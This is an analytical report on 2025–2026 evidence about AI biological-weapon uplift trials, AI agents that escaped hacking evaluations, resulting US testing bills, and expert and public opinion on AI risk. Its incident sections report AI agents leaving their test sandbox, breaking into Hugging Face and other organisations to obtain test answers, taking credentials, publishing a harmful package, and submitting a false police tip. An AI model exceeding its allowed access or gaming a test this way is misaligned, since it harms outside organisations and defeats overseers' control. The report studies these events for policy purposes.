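In April 2025, researchers, several of them at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, published the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, even with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the virologists.

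METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that developers had previously used benchmark exams to help rule out danger, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. Once models scored above experts, developers could no longer use the exams this way, though the high scores did not prove that the models were dangerous.

Anthropic faced this problem a month later with Claude Opus 4. In a small trial, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) later criticised trials of this kind for typically involving only 8 to 10 people. On 22 May Anthropic released the model under stricter precautions, called AI Safety Level 3. It added filters to block help with biological, chemical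 and nuclear weapons, and strengthened protection of the model's weights against theft.

Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed these precautions, though it had not established that they were necessary. The decision, which did not bind other companies, was a reasonable way to use weak evidence because customers still got the model and Anthropic could relax the filters later if they proved unnecessary.

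### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, then tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic code, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

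The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant only when the researchers excluded people who had missed too many sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

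Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed. They overestimated both how much AI would help and how well beginners would do without it.

A "non-significant" result can mean that AI made no difference or that the trial was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps to show which. The trial's main figure is the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

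(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. To see how far chance could have moved this figure, statisticians usually work with its logarithm, which here is about −0.24. The standard error of that logarithm is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62.

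Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which are large because only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, four in one group and five in the other. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the interval allows a rate with AI from 1.6% to 17%, or between about one and thirteen successes in a group of 77. The data are therefore compatible with AI either reducing beginners' chances of success or more than doubling them.

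Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had truly doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative, but they designed the analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had planned.

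The trial did show that very large effects were unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An uplift that large is well outside this trial's interval.

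### How a high score and a null result can both be right

The virology exam tested a model on questions that experts had written in technical language, whereas beginners in the laboratory trial had to work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and then do the physical work. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

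The benefit of AI can also be hard to detect when most people fail at a later step. Suppose a beginner must first choose the right method and then carry it out, and AI raises the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to 80%. If only 8% of people can do the practical work, overall success doubles from 3.2% to 6.4%. In a group of 77, that would be about five successes instead of two or three, a difference that a trial could easily miss.

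Zhang and colleagues tested only the part of the work done on a computer. They gave biology problems from eight sets to 57 people without specialist training, who worked with or without AI and had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

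Models working alone often did better than the people using them. A benchmark can therefore overstate what a beginner will get out of a model, and a trial can understate what a more skilful user would get.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, suggested a simpler reason for the laboratory result: the AI models gave bad advice. They reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the three core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. If only those 29 had a real chance, the success rate for the practical work was as high as 41%.

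Lack of practical skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had first appeared. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. That is a prediction, and better advice may only move people on to the next difficulty. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to treat the Active Site result as reassurance about current models.

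Researchers also disagree about how much practical skill an attacker would need. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher. But very few people in either group completed all three tasks.

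### Newer trials, and the question of experts

The newest uplift trial shows how companies can read too much into a small study. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection tested whether beginners could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with its model Beam than with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

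A small trial without a significant result cannot establish that. Comparing two AI models also cannot show how much either adds to a web search, but it is a sensible way to address the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would make matters worse.

Most trials study beginners, partly because they are easier to recruit. Trained biologists may be the greater worry, since they can ask precise questions, notice errors and do the practical work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a planning trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those who used AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Nobody has published a comparable trial of experts in a laboratory.

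Evidence from actual use also concerns people with training. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The company blocked them. The cases show that the concern is practical, but they don't establish that anyone intended an attack, because research of this kind often has legitimate uses.

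EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI has found newer models answer biology questions better but still struggle to design a small ring of DNA from start to finish. The trials showed the same gap between knowledge and finished work, although here the model struggles with a task done on a computer.

### What the evidence can justify

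A high benchmark score is enough to justify a closer test, because it shows that a model may have a dangerous ability. The cost is small for a large developer. METR put the whole Active Site trial at $1.9 million and the virology exam at roughly $0.4 million. Time is a bigger obstacle. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and its team had spent more than a year on the project. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, argues that trials are too slow and expensive to replace tests of the model itself. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether results from the quicker benchmarks are meaningful.

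Delaying a release requires stronger evidence, because it also keeps the model from people who would use it well. Officials should be able to say what the extra time is for. In the case of hacking, defenders can use it to repair software. The evidence that Mythos could write exploits and Mozilla's 271 repairs make a good case for giving defenders a head start.

Thirty days, the maximum under the June order, may be enough time for a company such as Mozilla. It looks short for many others, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws that Anthropic found in its first month of searching. A very long delay would achieve little, though, because open-weight models catch up. AISI found that they lag by four to seven months in hacking. According to The Decoder, the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that these figures do not predict how quickly open models will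 match the jump that Mythos made.

The benefit of a delay is less clear for biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a virus. A company could use the time to improve its filters, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but it could also do that before the model was ready. Thirty days, or even the 90 days in Trump's cancelled draft, would be too short to set up and run a laboratory trial.

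No published evidence would justify a general ban on releasing models, either for hacking or for biological weapons. The most alarming hacking results come from tests of models with their safeguards off, on networks without defenders, and a ban would also take a valuable tool away from people who repair software. On biology, the laboratory evidence on beginners is inconclusive, and the evidence on experts covers only plans, not laboratory work.

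The case is stronger for a narrower ban on publishing the weights of a highly capable model. METR accepts that a company can release a model first and tighten its safeguards later if a trial finds a problem, but only when the release is reversible. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, so AISI's tests of models without safeguards become a fair guide to what attackers could do. To justify the ban, a government would still need evidence that the model would help attackers substantially more than the open models they could already download.

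## Did the incidents of 2026 turn lawmakers towards compulsory tests?

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a real company, and members of Congress have cited the break-in ever since. Several of them had already proposed compulsory tests or audits, but the incidents gave supporters of these measures a better argument. Some lawmakers whose earlier bills required much less went on to propose strict rules.

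### Agents that left their tests

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks Anthropic had used on Mythos. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents running on this model got onto the internet, which the test did not allow, and shared their discoveries with one another. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. They searched for the answers and broke into Hugging Face to get them.

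The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) had already disclosed in late July that the agents had used accounts on four other services. The company reported no effect on its customers' data.

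OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake by the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the worst case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several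 hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it was calling the models' actions "misaligned", though narrow in scope. Its researchers had edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

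The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model that had not been given a hacking task. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). The model submitted a form on a police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it (Associated Press, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). Anthropic's October report also covered forms that a model had submitted to a government website, apparently the visa applications to the State Department.

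| Incident | When it happened | When those affected learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | From 10 July | Hugging Face detected it by 16 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude enters three organisations | Earliest case in April | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July | 30 July |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 7 October | By 9 October |

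Anthropic took at least 88 days to send a notice about its earliest case and 81 days to tell the police about the tip, going by the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). In both disclosures, Anthropic reported events it had not noticed when they happened. A legal deadline for reporting incidents usually starts when a company discovers one, so it would have done little to shorten the delay before Anthropic noticed these events.

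### What an incident report can establish

A single well-documented case proves that a behaviour can occur. After July, a sceptic could no longer reasonably say that models hacked only undefended practice networks, because they had hacked Hugging Face, a working company with a security team. Most of the details come from the developers, although the research groups METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

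These reports show much less about how often such incidents happen. Anthropic's three cases involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much wider search that found four incidents, or about 1 in 120 million transcripts. The rates differ by a factor of about 5,000, mainly because the second search covered so much more material. Neither rate measures the chance that a model with an open path to a real company will attack it. To estimate that, testers would have to give models the same opportunity many times in a controlled setting and count the attacks.

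The known cases are also a minimum, because companies find such incidents only if they look. For the same reason, it is useful to know when a company has looked and found none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that a review of recent internal tests had found no model breaking out of the company's sealed environments. Some models had exploited faulty set-ups, but without compromising outside systems.

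The reports also do not show how bad an incident could become. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, so the damage depended largely on where they looked for them. Agents with the same skill and a more destructive task might have done far more harm, but that is a prediction. The incidents themselves caused no known injuries or large financial losses.

The incidents are an awkward argument for compulsory tests before release, because the break-ins happened during such tests. A law requiring more hacking tests would create more chances for accidents unless it also required developers to contain the models properly. A review at public launch would also have missed OpenAI's research model. The summer's events make a stronger case for rules on internal use, secure test environments and prompt reporting. The police tip suggests another gap, because a law aimed at the most capable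 models might not cover Haiku 4.5.

### Bills that came before the break-in

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed compulsory tests about nine months earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models to the programme before putting them on the market.

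In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call (2026). OpenAI had not yet disclosed that its agents had reached the internet.

Anthropic's Mythos model influenced this draft bill more than runaway agents did. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and notes that Trahan wrote that the model moved her to back the bill. Obernolte had another reason to back it, as he had long wanted a federal law that would override state laws on AI.

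On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, the part of the draft that dealt with frontier models. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the break-in only two days earlier. The incident may have affected what the sponsors said about the bill, but they had been working on the text for weeks, so it can hardly be why they wrote it.

The sponsors' statements fit that reading. Only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, referred to the incident in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. She said that a leading AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week and that such events should not be kept secret. Obernolte talked about protecting Americans from catastrophic risk, giving developers clear rules and keeping the country ahead. Trahan and Scott Peters, a California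 Democrat, emphasised a single national standard.

### How the first FRONTIER Act would have worked

The bill relied on private assessors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed heavier duties on richer developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to apply because the benefits are spread over millions of users and the risk may be a very small chance of an enormous loss.

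No model would need approval, but an assessor who found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with possible renewal. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

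The bill would have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Its sponsors introduced it six weeks after Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic. They may have wanted to restrain improvised government action as well as dangerous models.

The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below those thresholds, so an official who wanted to suspend OpenAI's model would have had to argue that the model might do much more harm in future. The duty to report was broader. It applied to models in internal use and covered "loss of control", which would probably have included the break-in. In this case, the reporting duty would have been more useful than the assessors.

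Another bill introduced the same day drew more directly on the incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down a dangerous model. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). He also cited Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department could use these powers whether or not anyone had tested the model first.

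### September's momentum

Hawley and Blumenthal used the incidents to press for a vote on their old bill. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the damage agents could do, and that industry-led tests were not enough. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) linked the wider burst of activity that month to warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the incidents were one of at least two pressures on Congress.

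On 16 September, ARI and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate. They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from whistleblowers.

They overstated the evidence when they wrote that it should now be clear that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents showed that agents could escape a test and break into a company, which is far less serious than a threat to humanity. "Multi-agent" describes OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, since each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude. The demand for independent audits has better support, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs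 and misjudged them.

Three senators were negotiating a bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they wanted developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and the government to be able to block certain unsafe models, though a company could challenge that decision in court. They disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

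Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI safety before the August recess, so his involvement in September looks like a change of priorities. But he said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, which were unrelated to the summer's break-ins. He may have named the dangers his party found most persuasive.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. But the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its long election recess. Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

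### Three proposals in late 2026

By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, which did not include the Senate leaders' draft. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the first FRONTIER Act, none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests | Must the government approve a release? |
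|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department's programme | The developer must submit the model for testing first |
| First FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Licensed private assessors judge the largest developers' precautions | No, but officials could issue temporary emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Independent verification organisations | No, but officials could block a dangerous model |
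| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Independent verification organisations | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R), Don Beyer (D) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release |

The SAFE AI Act fits the incidents best. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer's staff began to use it, so they might have examined OpenAI's research model before it caused trouble. They could still have started too late, because agents in that project first got around their restrictions during training. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Under that rule, Hugging Face could presumably seek compensation from OpenAI without proving carelessness, though much would depend on the final wording.

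Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest about public release, because it would require a licence. That requirement would have made no difference to a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend more on the outside verifiers. Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill in October. Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the first FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

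Timing is the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, two years after the break-in that its sponsors cite. The first FRONTIER Act would have given officials only 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing assessors. But the assessors would still have had to obtain licences and hire staff before they could do much.

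An 18-month wait is long when developers release new frontier models every few months. But a government testing body needs skilled people and secure computers, and inexperienced evaluators could cause the kind of accident the tests are meant to prevent. Congress could reduce the delay by starting simpler duties, such as reporting incidents and sealing test environments, well before the full tests.

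### Which lawmakers changed position?

Hawley and Blumenthal had supported compulsory tests since 2025, so the incidents gave them a new argument for a position they already held. The six sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act had backed the draft it was based on in June. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Moran had proposed a bill on reporting dangerous AI activity, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Moran turned to shutdown powers after the disclosure.

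The best evidence that the incidents changed minds comes from Jacobs and Beyer. In March 2026 they introduced a bill about transparency in how companies build and train their models (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). Eight months later they wanted government standards and the power to stop a model, and both gave the incidents as a reason (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer also mentioned warnings from experts. Maloy, their Republican partner, made a more general case for outside checks and did not mention the incidents.

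Sen. Adam Schiff's change is larger but harder to explain. He introduced a bill on AI and copyright in February and another on protecting children from chatbots in June, according to his office's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). By December he was proposing licences for frontier models. The June bill came more than two months after the Mythos announcement, so Mythos alone had evidently not led him to propose a licensing law by then. But the earlier bills do not show that he opposed licences, since a senator can work on several subjects at once.

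Other events between July and December could also have moved these lawmakers, including warnings from employees of AI companies and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. The sponsors of at least one House bill, on AI systems that improve themselves, presented it as a response to a July statement by such employees, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The incidents probably did more to make the proposals stricter than to create interest in testing, since Mythos and earlier worries had already created that interest.

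The incidents did less to win over Republicans. Three Republicans had sponsored the first FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not joined the revised version by early December, though Trahan said they were still talking. The three new proposals had one Republican sponsor between them.

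## How much weight did expert warnings and public fear carry?

Besides the break-ins, lawmakers who wanted compulsory tests in late 2026 could cite warnings from people who build AI and polls showing that most Americans were worried. Opinions like these are a different kind of evidence from test results. An expert's estimate may indicate how dangerous AI is if the expert has good grounds for it, while a poll is a better guide to what the public will accept.

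### Experts' estimates of extinction

The May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI was a single sentence that called reducing the risk "a global priority". It was short enough for people with very different views to sign, but it gave no probability or date and did not mention testing.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It gave each participant one of three questions asking for a numerical estimate of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

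| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. The researchers who were asked about losing control of AI gave a median twice as high, even though that is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error and a smaller survey in 2022 produced the same two medians. Naming a specific route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The 5% figure is therefore a rough summary of opinion, much less reliable than a success rate in a hacking test.

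The average also depends on how it is calculated. Half of the researchers who answered the first question said 5% or less, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Someone arguing for tests can also cite the survey result used in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

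Who answers matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median answer to a similar question was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most.

### Newer estimates

The 2023 survey is now old, but researchers still use it as a measure of expert opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares it with the answers of 241 language models to the same question. The models' median was 10%, and they agreed with one another far more than the human experts did. Their agreement doesn't count for much, because they learned from much of the same human writing and are nothing like 241 independent experts.

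*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a newer survey of experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. The paper suggests that not knowing the arguments leads experts to underrate the risk. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern.

The most alarming recent figures come from individuals. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists several:

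- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Averaging these estimates would not make sense because they cover different periods and make different assumptions. The three are also not a random sample of AI researchers. Staff at the leading companies see models that outsiders have not, so officials have good reason to ask them what they have seen. But an estimate without the observations behind it gives officials little to check.

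Forecasters can be badly wrong even about a modest experiment, as they were about the Active Site laboratory trial. They could at least learn from the trial's result, but nobody has a result to check forecasts of extinction against.

### What Americans told pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Overall, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, with 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

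This finding holds up well when the options change. In February, the Pew Research Center let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, but 63% still said AI was advancing "too quickly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

Questions about human survival are much more sensitive to wording. In September, Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The widely quoted 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But people can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

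Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of registered voters said in early summer that AI was *likely* to cause human extinction. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. The three polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, but a politician who says three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill them is misreading Quinnipiac's result.

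Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys from 2026 about AI more generally. More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the size of the gap depended on the answers available. Pew offered a middle option, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative side led by almost six to one in Pew's survey and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

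### Polls on testing itself

Americans strongly support safety checks in every poll that asks about them, though by very different margins.

| Proposal | Pollster and month (2026) | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 71% | 13% |
| Required government review, rather than voluntary | AI Policy Institute, June | 65% | 22% |
| Federal national-security testing | AI Policy Institute, June | 59% | 23% |
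| Independent review before deployment | Verasight, June | 89% | 11% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Quinnipiac, September | 86% | 9% |

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most useful of these polls because it asked about oversight in eight ways, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. Republicans and Democrats backed compulsory testing equally, at 72%. Support for required government review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%. The institute polled voters about a week after President Trump signed an order making such review voluntary.

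Its weakness is that the 1,007 likely voters came from online panels that anyone can join. Roser excluded such polls, noting that in one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with a Holocaust-denying statement, compared with 3% in Pew's random sample.

The 89% in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) probably overstates firm support. The survey's published answers add up to 100% without a "not sure", whereas 16% of the institute's respondents were unsure about compulsory testing. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough to answer. Many people evidently support safety checks in principle but have no view on who should do them.

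In a January 2025 poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 87% of British adults said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI wanted such a law, so the poll's wording may have encouraged support. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly British and American research, found that both publics may be more concerned than optimistic, but cautioned against generalising to other countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* supports that caution, as it places Americans near the pessimistic end of its international rankings.

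### Where opinion changed policy

The clearest documented link between an expert warning and a testing policy comes from Britain. In the October 2023 speech announcing the AI Safety Institute, Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement but also said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. The statement was a reason for him to create an institute that could study the danger, but apparently not to pass a law.

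In the United States, warnings were not enough to keep a policy in place. Trump revoked the reporting duty even though the extinction statement and the survey were both well known, and his officials returned to testing only because of Mythos.

Public opinion explains the timing even less well. In a February 2026 poll, before the Mythos announcement and the change in American policy, 63% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In September, after both, the share was 64%.

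Public opinion may have mattered more in the autumn. When Trump signed the accord with AI companies, the midterm elections were five weeks away and 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that he wanted to reassure voters. Some Democrats were already demanding more. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

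After the elections, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters had backed guardrails and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. But she had supported federal rules since June and had given Mythos as the reason, so the voters strengthened a case she was already making.

### AI in the midterm elections

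Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and commentators disagreed about how much AI had helped them. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, added that AI was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and resentment of wealthy interests.

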